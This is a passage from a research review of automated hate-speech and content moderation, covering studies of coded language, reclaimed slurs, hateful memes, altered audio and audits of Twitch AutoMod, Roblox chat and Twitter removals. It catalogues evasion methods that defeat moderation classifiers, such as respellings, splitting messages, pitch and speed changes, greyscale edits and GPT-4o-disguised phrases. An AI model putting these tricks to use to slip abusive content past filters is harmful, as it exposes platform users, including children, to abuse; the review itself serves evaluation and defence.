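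Some codes remained much harder to detect than others. With the new taxonomy, GPT-5.4 detected 94% of posts that contained respellings but only 71% of those that gave an ordinary word a new meaning, up from 80% and 56% without a taxonomy. The taxonomy helped especially with reversible ciphers, where GPT-5.4's recall rose from 59% to 95%. Firoozfar and colleagues used their own categories for this breakdown, which may favour their taxonomy.

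The models also had to find the exact coded expressions. The new taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's recall on that task from 48% to 62%, but lowered its precision from 79% to 71%. A post that contains coded language may not break any rule, because people also use codes to discuss permitted subjects. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend their method for initial screening rather than automatic removal.

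*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) tests whether five language models can detect coded language in Chinese Google Maps reviews. Reviewers use such codes to hide a bad review of a restaurant or other business inside text that looks positive or neutral. The title translates a coded complaint about food that relies on similar-sounding Chinese words. Wan and colleagues labelled 7,744 reviews and found coded language in 900. They gave the models a definition and examples in the prompt.

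| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 80% |

Coded reviews are much rarer in practice than in this dataset. When Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese-language restaurant reviews without preselecting them, only 19 (0.35%) were coded. If the test covered all 7,744 reviews, Gemini wrongly flagged about 6% of the ordinary ones. At the natural rate, it would catch about 32 of the 35 coded reviews in every 10,000 but also flag almost 600 ordinary ones, so only about 5% of the reviews it flagged would be coded. That share might be higher in practice, since some of the ordinary reviews were included in the dataset because they resembled coded ones.

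Detecting a code is also easier than understanding it. Wan and colleagues asked the models to predict a reviewer's star rating from the text. GPT-5 mini's average squared error was 0.52 on ordinary reviews and 0.68 on coded ones. Replacing the codes with their plain meanings lowered the error to 0.55, but it did not help DeepSeek. Not all codes hide criticism. The most common one, used 102 times, is a playful spelling of a very common Chinese word.

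### Dog whistles

Dog whistles are harder to test because the phrases look ordinary. *IYKYK* describes an earlier study, from 2023, in which Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 300 dog whistles. They asked a language model to explain hidden meanings. They also gave it only a definition of a dog whistle, had it produce examples, and compared these with the glossary.

Asking a model to explain a phrase tests whether it can help a moderator who already suspects that phrase, while asking it for examples comes closer to testing whether it can find terms that nobody has reported. But a glossary can confirm only terms that researchers already know, so a model that named a real new dog whistle would get no credit for it.

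*IYKYK* is a more recent test of whether language models can identify and decode the private vocabulary of extremist groups. Experts decide whether a word belongs to a particular group's language, so a model can get credit for words outside an existing glossary if an expert recognises them.

### Reclaimed slurs and the opposite error

A classifier trained to detect hidden hostility may also detect it where there is none. Reclaimed slurs are a good test because the same word can express either contempt or friendship. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 English posts, 100 each for a slur against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

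The audit covers four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard) and four general language models, with Perspective for comparison. Agreement with the community was low for all of them. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, kappa was zero or negative for almost every system, and the highest value was 0.04.

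WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful. Its designers built it to screen requests to AI systems, not social media posts, so this result mainly shows that it is a poor choice for a social platform. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the slurs against Black people and gay men at high rates, and it assigned most reclaimed and hostile posts to the same category, hate. Whether a system was built for moderation did not predict how well it performed.

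These results arose partly because the community members assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt did not tell the general models to assume this. A reader who knows nothing about the author could reasonably judge the post differently. Platforms often lack this information too, so the test is realistic, but it does not show that the models would fail if given it.

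Chance and Chang then gave the systems more guidance where they could, which for most models meant adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use along with the assumption about the author. With this guidance, Gemma 2 mostly changed wrong judgments to correct ones, while Llama 3 and WildChat (a small model based on Llama) more often changed correct judgments to wrong ones. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with this guidance, were more accurate than a system that called every post reclaimed.

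ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. The researchers added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the audit. But its average estimate fell for both hostile and reclaimed posts, by 0.06 and 0.13 respectively. For the slur against Black people, the two falls were nearly equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. Adding the sentence worked much like raising the threshold for flagging posts. It improved the score because ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed posts and most of the test posts were reclaimed, but it also made the system more likely to miss real abuse.

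### Catching more without blocking more

A classifier can catch more disguised hate by getting better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones, or by flagging more posts of every kind, including satire and in-group speech. To know which has happened, researchers need to measure how often it flags harmless posts.

Some results do suggest better judgment. In the test of coded language by Firoozfar and colleagues, the new taxonomy raised GPT-5.4's average precision from 81% to 85% and its average recall from 77% to 84%, with both averages covering coded and ordinary posts. The model therefore did not simply label more posts as coded. However, a platform would still have to tell hateful posts from harmless ones, which is a different task from telling coded posts from ordinary ones.

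Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, tried to improve hate detection by training a BERT-based classifier on sarcastic Reddit comments before training it on hate speech. On a dataset of 998 comments with both open and implicit hate, recall rose by 9.7%, and a measure of how well the classifier separated hateful from harmless comments across all thresholds rose by 7.8%. On implicit hate alone, meaning hostility without slurs or open insults, precision rose by about 8% but recall fell by 7.4%. The extra training made the classifier more often correct when it flagged a comment as implicit hate, but it also missed more of that hate.

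Each of these experiments covers only part of the problem. Cabrera and colleagues did not test reclaimed slurs, and Chance and Chang did not test hate that avoids slurs. Metin and Keküllüoğlu measured errors on both hateful and harmless sarcasm, but compared different systems rather than trying to improve one. A better experiment would measure a single system's errors on sarcastic hate, harmless satire and in-group speech before and after changing it.

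Giving classifiers more context might help in cases where more instructions don't. Chance and Chang recommend human review when the meaning of a post depends on who wrote it, since the text alone may not be enough to determine what it means. Sarcasm often depends on what the writer is replying to, and a platform can supply that automatically. The models in SarcasTraps made many mistakes even though they had the title of each discussion. Metin and Keküllüoğlu did not test them without the titles, so the effect of that context is unknown.

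## Controlled tests of image and audio classifiers on cartoons, memes and songs

A text classifier works directly on the words of a post. For a cartoon or a song, software must first convert the picture or sound into a form a classifier can score, and this conversion can lose some of the meaning.

### How an image classifier works

A conventional image safety classifier has two parts. The first turns the picture into a long list of numbers that represents its content. Developers often use CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million examples. The second, much smaller part learns from labelled pictures which lists tend to belong to unsafe images, and then scores new pictures.

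A vision-language model takes a picture and a written instruction as input and outputs text. The instruction can contain the platform's rule, so moderators can change the rule without collecting new training pictures. These models are usually slower and more expensive to run.

### Photographs and paintings in UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared five conventional classifiers with three vision-language models, all of which are now old. It tested them on about 10,000 images labelled as safe or unsafe, half from the web and half from an online gallery of AI-generated pictures. The unsafe images fell into 11 categories, including violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate.

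GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, did best overall with an F1 score of 0.71, but it took about 50 minutes and $20 to check 1,000 images. Hate was among the hardest categories. Q16, a conventional classifier, did best on it, with an F1 score of only 0.53. Q16 missed 31% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless images in that category. GPT-4V missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 42%. GPT-4.1 later showed a similar pattern with Turkish sarcasm.

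Seven of the eight classifiers covered sexual content, which makes it the best category for comparing web images with AI-generated ones.

| Classifier | F1 on web images | F1 on AI-generated images |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| SD_Filter | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 |

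Five classifiers did worse on the AI-generated images. MultiHeaded, which its developers had trained only on AI-generated images, did better on them. The difference therefore seems to depend partly on a classifier's training data, as the account of shortcuts would predict.

Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the AI-generated images the classifiers missed looked like paintings or consisted of several small pictures in a grid. To test each feature, they took 40 realistic web images, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that the classifiers had correctly flagged. They used an image generator to redraw each one as an oil painting at six strengths, from barely altered to heavily stylised, and also made three grid versions of each. After they removed cases in which the redrawing had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 versions remained.

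NudeNet and NSFW_Detector classified these versions for sexual content, and Q16 classified them for violence. All three were trained only on real-world images. The share of images they classified correctly generally fell as the painting style got stronger and as the grids got finer. This is close to a pure test of style shifting, because the content stays the same while the medium changes.

The test was also very small. The classifiers had judged every original correctly, so their accuracy could only stay the same or fall, and some of the fall might have happened with any edit, whatever the style. Redrawing the photographs as other photographs would have shown how much, but the experiment didn't do this. Oil paintings also keep most of a photograph's shading and detail, whereas a cartoon may reduce a person to a few lines. Cartoons could therefore be harder to detect, but the experiment didn't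 include any.

### Whether a drawing of something unsafe is still unsafe

Qu and colleagues say it is an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form. They chose to judge each image by its content and intention, regardless of medium. Some of the classifications they counted as mistakes would have been correct under a different rule.

Whether style should affect moderation probably depends on the harm. A rule against nudity may reasonably treat a painting differently from a photograph. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents another image moderation model, includes an artwork of an exposed person among its examples and notes that nudes have long been an important subject in art. But a hateful cartoon can make the same claim about a group as a hateful sentence. The Croatian *Pied Piper* film broke Meta's rules even though it showed only animated rats.

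A classifier that passes a painted nude may be missing a violation or applying an exemption for art. A test can distinguish the two only if its labels follow the platform's own rule. Otherwise, a platform that trains its classifier on those labels could remove art that its rules allow.

### Newer image moderators

Qu and colleagues trained PerspectiveVision, a newer version of a vision-language classifier, on their labelled images. It scored an F1 of 0.68 on a separate set of AI-generated images, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4V. Training on AI-generated images seems to help, but the researchers tested the model on other datasets and on images with added noise, not on the redrawn photographs.

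Later developers have also built moderators from vision-language models. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes one that covers both natural and synthetic images and lets a platform set its own threshold. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety classifiers with human judgments of 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with the human judgments on 59% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 74%, and Moderation API on 89%.

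High agreement on ordinary images doesn't guarantee stable verdicts when an image's look changes. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) made simple changes to colour, sharpness and noise, and all three commercial services they tested (from OpenAI, Amazon and Google) passed images they had previously flagged. Converting images to greyscale, stylistically the mildest of these changes, reversed 1–4% of the services' verdicts on pornographic images and 16% of OpenAI's verdicts on a set of sexual, violent and self-harm images from UnsafeBench.

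Converting a photograph to greyscale does not change its medium, and Alecci and colleagues did not redraw any images as cartoons. The 17 images from UnsafeBench therefore remain the most direct evidence here about changing a picture's medium, but they were tested only on classifiers that are now outdated.

### Memes that are harmful only in combination

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) show how a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be insulting together. Their example is a picture of a skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today". The meme becomes kind if the skunk is replaced with roses, and harmless if the caption is changed to a plain statement about how skunks smell.

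Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a dataset around such near-copies, which they call "benign confounders". A classifier that processes only the caption must give the skunk and the roses the same score, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that processes only the picture has the same problem with the two skunks. Only a system that combines the picture and the caption can get all three right.

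The researchers started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. They removed memes with slurs, because a slur makes the caption hateful by itself. Trained annotators rebuilt the remaining candidates with licensed stock images, rated them for hate and, where possible, made harmless near-copies of the hateful ones. This produced 10,000 memes, which took an average of 27 minutes each. In the test set, 40% of memes are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined, 10% are hateful through the picture or caption alone, 40% are harmless near-copies, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

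The test set is balanced, so guessing would be 50% accurate. In 2020, classifiers that processed only the picture scored 52–53%, and one that processed only the caption scored 63%. The best system that used both picture and caption reached 69%, compared with 85% for trained people.

Accuracy has improved considerably since then. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the ProKDA method and compared it with other recent systems, including ALARM, RA-HMD and MemeReason.

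| System | Accuracy on Hateful Memes |
|---|---:|
| Best combined system, 2020 | 69.5% |
| ALARM, without task-specific training, 2026 | 75.8% |
| RA-HMD, 2025 | 80.8% |
| MemeReason, 2026 | 81.2% |
| ProKDA, 2026 | 83.5% |
| Trained people, 2020 | 84.7% |

Most of the recent figures come from the systems' own papers, so small differences between them may reflect test conditions.

ProKDA trains a fairly small vision-language model in three stages. For each training meme, GPT-4o writes search queries, retrieves background from Wikipedia and explains how the picture and caption work together. The model first learns from these explanations, then learns to answer yes or no, and finally trains further on the memes it classified with the least confidence.

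Without special training, the model was right 63% of the time. Training it only to give verdicts raised accuracy to 76%, and adding the first stage, which teaches it the background, raised accuracy to 82%. The last stage added less than two points. In the formal model's terms, the background supplies some of the common ground that a meme's audience already has.

The remaining errors came mainly from memes whose hostility was very indirect, with no insulting word and no obvious target. In one, an everyday caption about food was insulting only because of the people pictured. Xu and colleagues note that people may also misjudge such cases.

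ProKDA's near-human results don't show that the problem is almost solved. The training and test memes come from the same dataset, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that dataset. Annotators also rebuilt the memes with stock images, which may look quite unlike the cartoons people share. As with coded reviews, precision would probably be much lower on a platform, where hateful memes are rarer than in the test.

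General models that haven't been trained for the task do less well. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did best of several leading models, with 79% accuracy on 354 memes from another dataset, HarMeme. Its AUROC was 0.78, meaning it would rank a random harmful meme above a random harmless one 78% of the time. Kimi K2.6 was only slightly better than chance on that measure. Stronger models have appeared since. Xu and colleagues did not compare ProKDA with closed commercial models because safety filters might block answers about very harmful memes.

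A platform may also use a service that doesn't check images for hate. According to OpenAI's documentation, its free moderation service checks only text for hate and harassment. The service flagged 11.5% of the 11,605 images that Alecci and colleagues submitted from the Hateful Memes dataset. This is not a recall figure, because many of the memes are harmless and the service checks images only for other kinds of content. A developer could extract each caption and submit it as text, but the captions of the memes that Kiela and colleagues designed often seem harmless by themselves.

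### From sound to text

Most audio moderation seems to begin with speech recognition, which produces a transcript for a text classifier to score. Companies rarely publish the details, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, infer this design from how commercial products respond to requests.

Speech recognition errors carry over to the text classifier. As an invented example, suppose the recogniser gets the important words right in 90% of spoken clips, and the classifier catches 80% of violations when the transcript is right and none when it is wrong. The system then catches 72% of violations. If singing reduced the recogniser's accuracy to 60%, the system would catch only 48% with the same classifier. A wrong word can also cause over-blocking by making harmless speech look like a violation.

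Even a perfect transcript omits tone of voice and background sounds as well as the tune. Hee, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Recent Advances in Online Hate Speech Moderation* (2024) that tone and intonation can substantially change what spoken words mean, and that background sounds can supply context. They also list accents, noise and poor recordings as causes of transcription errors. Some meme classifiers similarly lose detail because they first turn the picture into a written description.

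Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by classifying the sound itself. One method converts a recording into a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each frequency is over time, and analyses it with an image-recognition network. Such a system can in principle use tone as well as words. Hee and colleagues describe this research as still developing, partly because there is little data.

### Commercial audio moderation under altered speech

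Wang and colleagues tested five commercial products with a method called metamorphic testing. The tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the correct verdict, and counts an error if the product's verdict changes anyway. For example, if listeners still hear the same insult after the tester adds a sound effect, the product should still flag it.

The researchers collected 2,000 clips in English and Chinese from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok to find realistic changes. Twenty annotators judged whether each clip was harmful, whether someone had altered it to avoid moderation, and how. The researchers identified 14 types of alteration in these clips. Some change a basic property of the sound, such as speed, pitch or volume. Others combine several such changes into an effect, like an echo. The last two change the pronunciation or break up the flow of speech.

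For the main test, the researchers used text-to-speech software to turn abusive, pornographic and spam messages into audio. They kept the clips that a moderation product flagged, altered them and resubmitted them. Three annotators checked a sample of 2,000 altered clips and rated them an average of 4.9 out of 5 for still being harmful and 4.3 for being recognisable.

| Product | Language tested | Average error rate | Lowest and highest rate for a type of change |
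|---|---|---:|---:|
| AssemblyAI | English | 18.3% | 0–76% |
| Gladia | English | 38.6% | 0–97% |
| Nextdata | Chinese | 16.7% | 0–97% |
| Baidu | Chinese | 35.1% | 1–100% |
| Tencent | Chinese | 51.1% | 0–100% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages because the averages depend on which alterations the researchers chose. Every product performed well on some alterations and failed on most clips with others. Replacing important words with similar-sounding ones, or changing the accent, caused error rates of 13–91%.

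These rates leave out violations that a product missed before any alteration. Tencent flagged only 33 of 100 plain spam clips, for example, while AssemblyAI flagged 99 of 100 plain pornographic ones. The commercial tests also used only harmful clips, so the table doesn't show which product is best overall.

As a defence, Wang and colleagues then retrained Roblox's open model for moderating voice chat on altered clips, some of them harmless speech. Averaged across the types of alteration, its error rate fell from about 50% to 7% on insults and from 63% to 7% on pornographic speech, while the share of harmless clips it wrongly flagged rose from about 1% to 3%. The test clips contained the same 14 types of alteration as the training clips, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a new type, such as singing.

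Some of the alterations, such as changes in speed or pitch, resemble parts of singing. These caused errors in only 1–5% of clips with the two English products, but in 2–62% with the three Chinese ones. These results provide little basis for predicting how the products would perform on songs. Singers also stretch vowels, follow a melody and often sing over instruments, which could affect speech recognition more than a uniform change in pitch.

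### How little labelled music there is

Researchers need labelled songs to test classifiers on music, and few seem to be available. Hee and colleagues list 27 public hate speech datasets, mostly in English. Thirteen contain text, nine images, three videos and only two audio. The larger collections of harmful audio consist of speech. MuTox, for example, has well over 100,000 clips in 30 languages but no section on music.

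Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) provide one of the few exceptions in *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*. They narrowed 620 Punjabi songs from YouTube to 397 and divided these into 2,396 lyric segments of about 30 seconds each, or roughly 20 hours of music. Four native speakers labeled the segments using the lyrics, sound and video, and marked 705 (29%) as toxic. The researchers had deliberately included songs with themes such as violence and drugs, so the 29% is not an estimate for Punjabi music in general.

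Violence appeared in 539 of the toxic segments, references to gangs in 227 and drugs in 133. Misogyny appeared in only 20, caste-based abuse in two and religious hostility in none, so the dataset is of little use for testing whether a classifier can detect hatred of a group in songs. A toxic segment also doesn't necessarily break a platform's rules, since many platforms would allow a commercial song about guns or gangs.

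In these labels, a song's mood is a poor guide to whether it is toxic. The annotators gave 70% of the toxic segments a positive overall sentiment, compared with 64% of the others, but they often disagreed about sentiment and agreed much more about toxicity. About 80% of the toxic segments stated the harmful content openly, 15% only implied it, and the rest did both. An accurate transcript might therefore be enough to detect most of these songs.

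Kaur and colleagues have not yet tested a classifier on the songs. Others may find it difficult to repeat such a test exactly, because copyright prevents the researchers from sharing the lyrics or recordings. They provide links and timestamps instead, and some of the videos may disappear.

Neither they nor Wang and colleagues compared spoken and sung versions of the same words, so the claim that singing helps a message get past moderation rests mostly on field reports, such as those on extremist songs and Lego-style propaganda videos. A song may stay online because the speech recogniser transcribed it wrongly, the text classifier did not detect its meaning, or the platform allows it. Metamorphic testing could distinguish the first two causes. The same person would speak and then sing each message, with and without instruments, and researchers would record the transcription errors, the classifier's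 verdicts and how many listeners still understood the words.

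## Audits of moderation on Twitch, Roblox and Twitter

A laboratory test measures how a classifier scores posts that researchers have already labelled, and whether rewording them changes the score. On a live platform, word filters, user reports, human reviewers and account suspensions also affect what happens to a post. An outside audit captures these effects, which a laboratory test misses, but the researchers usually see only whether a message stayed up and have to infer why.

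Researchers have recently audited moderation by sending test messages through Twitch's chat filter, recording chat between players on Roblox, and checking which tweets were still online after five months.

### Test messages on Twitch

Twitch is a live video site where viewers type comments in a chat beside the stream. A streamer can turn on AutoMod, a machine-learning filter that holds suspect messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Streamers set its strictness on a five-point scale, from no filtering to maximum.

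For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up Twitch streams that only their team could see and sent in messages from four research datasets. One automated account sent the messages, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held. This let the researchers control the input while Twitch's own system moderated it. They sent about 300,000 messages across their experiments, and Twitch banned their accounts so often that they had to create 30.

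The table shows the results at maximum strictness. The figures for harmless messages are calculated from the published rates.

| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Sentences written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real tweets with implicit hate | 6% | 3% |
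| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod flagged 6.8% of the hateful messages in the two implicit-hate datasets combined. On DynaHate it flagged hateful and harmless messages equally often, so its flags did not help distinguish between them. Nearly 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages it flagged contained swear words. In three of the datasets, about 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no swear words.

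Changing AutoMod's strictness made little difference. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it flagged 5.3% of hateful messages at its lowest active setting and 6.4% at its highest. If AutoMod compares a score with a threshold, most implicit hate must score well below even the strictest threshold, so a streamer can't catch it by choosing a stricter setting.

Some of the messages AutoMod missed may not break Twitch's rules, because the labels come from the datasets. ToxiGen's labels depend partly on another classifier's predictions. The SBIC result is harder to dismiss, since Shukla and colleagues counted only posts that every annotator had found offensive. AutoMod missed 81% of these, though offensive posts aren't always hate speech.

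### Adding a slur to a post that had passed

To test how much AutoMod relies on slurs, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive SBIC posts that it had missed and checked by hand that none contained a slur. They then used a program to replace the name of the group in each post with a slur for the same group. AutoMod blocked all 110 new versions.

This comes close to a causal test because it compares each post with itself, changing only the slurs. Comparing posts that contain slurs with other hateful posts wouldn't show that the slurs made the difference, because the two groups may also differ in length, topic or amount of swearing. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, since AutoMod's verdicts did not change when the researchers sent messages in a different order.

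The test shows that adding a slur was enough to get these posts blocked, but not that AutoMod responds only to slurs. The researchers chose posts that had already passed, so the detection rate could only rise. Twitch also bans hateful slurs themselves, so blocking the new versions was correct. A useful further test would replace the slurs in blocked posts with the groups' ordinary names and count how many then passed. Ravuru and Srivastava made this kind of change when they removed insults from toxic comments, but they tested research classifiers rather than a live platform.

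Twitch also seems to have a word filter separate from AutoMod. Some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue, and most of these contained particular slurs. Shukla and colleagues estimate that this filter accounted for 37% of the detected hate against Black people in two of the datasets, but only 6% of the detected hate against Jews and 9% against Muslims. A word list protects a group better if it includes more of the slurs used against that group.

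AutoMod's reliance on certain words also causes over-blocking. Twitch allows some sensitive terms when a user clearly means them in an empowering way. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs, and had GPT-4o write positive, neutral or educational sentences around them. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at maximum. (The paper's abstract says "up to 89.5%", which is the figure for the middle setting.)

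These percentages apply to phrases that the researchers expected to cause trouble. AutoMod flagged far fewer of the harmless messages in the four datasets. Flagged messages go to a queue, where a moderator who is watching may approve them after a short wait. On a small stream with no moderator, they may never appear.

Typing tricks also helped sensitive phrases get past AutoMod. It flagged every test sentence that contained such a phrase unchanged, but only 0–42% after GPT-4o disguised the phrase, depending on which of six tricks GPT-4o used. AutoMod still recognised almost every disguised version of a few very common slurs.

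None of these tests compares a plain message with a joke or song that makes the same claim. They do suggest that someone trying to get a hostile message past AutoMod has little need for either, since leaving out slurs and swear words may be enough.

### Rewording after a block on Roblox

Automated moderation on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces blocked text in chat messages with hash marks, often leaving the rest of the message readable. Players can therefore see which text was blocked and try again.

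For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded video of the public chat in four popular games, each with one setting for ages 9 and over and another for ages 13 and over. They used text recognition software to turn the video into about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. In a two-hour sample that they also transcribed by hand, the software recovered 92% of the messages. Roblox had masked some or all of the text in 88,273 messages, or about 4%.

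Two annotators labelled a random sample of 50-message conversations to see what the filter had left visible. They judged 287 of the 1,967 English conversations (15%) to be unsafe. This is not the filter's failure rate, because nobody knows how many of the masked messages were really unsafe. A single unsafe message could also be enough for a whole conversation to count as unsafe.

The researchers then used a language model to search the full collection and read 440 of the conversations it flagged. They confirmed that 322 were unsafe, including cases of grooming, harassment, sexual messages and threats. They had also instructed the model to treat mild swearing and any talk of being gay or lesbian as unsafe. A platform that adopted this definition would block many harmless conversations, and some of the content that Kaushik and colleagues say escaped moderation may not warrant removal.

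Some of the violent and sexual messages were role play, with players speaking as characters in a story. Role play is a change of genre, but people normally talk this way in these games, so it isn't good evidence that the players were trying to get past the filter.

The evidence of deliberate evasion comes from 94 users, selected from those with at least seven masked messages. Kaushik and colleagues read 12,612 messages to see what these users did after a block. Some respelled a word, rephrased the sentence or used a short substitute that others would recognise. Some tried one version after another until one got through the filter. The most common method was to split a message across several lines.

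These are mostly typing tricks and code words, but a message can also be split without changing any of its words. Splitting works when a filter checks each message separately, as AutoMod also appears to do. Shukla and colleagues sent AutoMod 100 hateful posts, and it blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they placed harmless posts in between.

Kaushik and colleagues do not report how often users reworded a blocked message or what share of the new versions got through. They aimed to list the methods, and stopped reading once further users added nothing new. Roblox had blocked all 94 users repeatedly, so these users may have reworded their messages more often than other players do.

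The success rate of rewording would be hard to calculate from these recordings. If Roblox masks a second attempt completely, researchers see only hash marks and can't tell whether the user was repeating the blocked message or saying something else. Successful attempts remain readable, so counting only the attempts researchers can identify would make rewording look more effective than it is.

The masking hides over-blocking for the same reason. One user seemed to be rewording a sentence just to tell another player their first name. Roblox may have good reasons to stop children from sharing personal details, but the example shows that a reworded message isn't necessarily abusive.

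Kaushik and colleagues recommend checking for respellings with simple matching software and judging messages in the context of the conversation. Because analysing every conversation would be expensive, they suggest reserving closer checks for users whom the filter has blocked many times. This could catch messages split into parts, but it would also apply to users the filter had repeatedly blocked by mistake.

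### Hateful tweets after five months

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, studied ordinary tweets not written for a test. They started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. From these they drew samples totalling 540,000 original tweets, covering eight languages and four countries where most tweets were in English.

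Three native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's hate speech policy at the time. This reduced the risk of counting a tweet as a moderation failure when the rules allowed it. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50.

In February 2023, the researchers checked which tweets were still available. The table covers a random sample of 240,000 tweets, 30,000 in each of the eight languages. The annotators looked for scams and adult content in only a third of the sampled tweets.

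| Content | Tweets | Removed after five months |
|---|---:|---:|
| All hate speech | 706 | 20% |
| Violent hate speech | 60 | 20% |
| Scams | 147 | 56% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50% |

About 80% of the hateful tweets were therefore still online. The 20% figure overstates Twitter's removals because it includes tweets that users may have deleted themselves. Only 8.6% of the hateful tweets had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account, and some of those suspensions may have had other causes. Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted a hateful tweet in the sample and 8.2% of the other users.

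Tonneau and colleagues estimated that being hateful raised a tweet's chance of removal by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on how they adjusted for language and other features of the tweets and accounts. The increase was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Most of those removals came from account suspensions, so Twitter may have recognised many scammers by how their accounts behaved, without interpreting the tweets.

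Twitter removed violent hate, such as explicit calls for physical harm, no more often than other hate. The comparison included only 60 violent tweets, so it could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points. Tweets that all three annotators called hateful were no more likely to disappear than tweets that only one did, so borderline cases alone can't explain the low removal rate.

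Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, about a month after the tweets were posted. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the enforcement they measured to the earlier moderation team, partly because platforms usually act soon after a post appears, but they had no record of when each tweet disappeared. Their results may not apply to X today.

If 80 of 100 hateful cartoons were still online after five months, that would be no better than the survival rate for hateful tweets in general, so it would provide no evidence that using a cartoon instead of plain text helped. A researcher would need to compare the cartoons with plain posts that make similar claims, from similar accounts. Reliably detecting an increase in survival from 80% to 85% would take roughly 900 of each, which is more than all the hateful tweets in this random sample.

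Even a clear difference would not prove that the classifier missed the cartoons. As with the animated film from Croatia, reviewers may have seen them and left them up, or the rules may have allowed them.

### Why rare violations lower precision

Hateful tweets made up an average of 0.29% of the random sample across the eight languages, from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. As with the coded restaurant reviews, this rarity makes high precision difficult to achieve.

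At that rate, a million tweets include 2,900 hateful ones and 997,100 others. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 2,320 tweets correctly and 19,942 by mistake, so only about 10% of the flagged tweets are hateful. The table compares this with a classifier that catches more hate but makes more mistakes. The recall and false-positive rates are illustrative.

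| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| Harmless tweets wrongly flagged | 2% | 5% |
| Hateful tweets caught | 2,320 | 2,610 |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 19,942 | 49,855 |
| Total flagged | 22,262 | 52,465 |
| Precision | 10% | 5% |

The second classifier catches 290 more hateful tweets but also flags almost 30,000 more harmless ones, about 100 for each extra hateful tweet. If a platform removed everything it flagged, almost all the extra removals would be legitimate speech.

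The same classifiers would look excellent in a laboratory test where half the posts are hateful, with a precision of 98% for the first and 95% for the second. To reach even 50% precision on the million tweets with the same recall, the first classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.23% of the harmless tweets.

Even a search for very explicit wording can return mostly false positives. Tonneau and colleagues searched the full day of tweets for nine phrases that call outright for killing members of a religious or racial group. Of the 90 matches, they judged only five to be genuine violent hate. Posts that quoted or mentioned hate were also a common source of false positives for the classifiers they tested.

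Those classifiers included Perspective, GPT-5.1 and the most downloaded open models for each language. None combined high precision with high recall. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low. The biggest source of false alarms was rude or aggressive language that did not attack a protected group. GPT-4.1 had similar difficulty with harmless sarcasm in the Turkish test.

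### Ranking posts for human review

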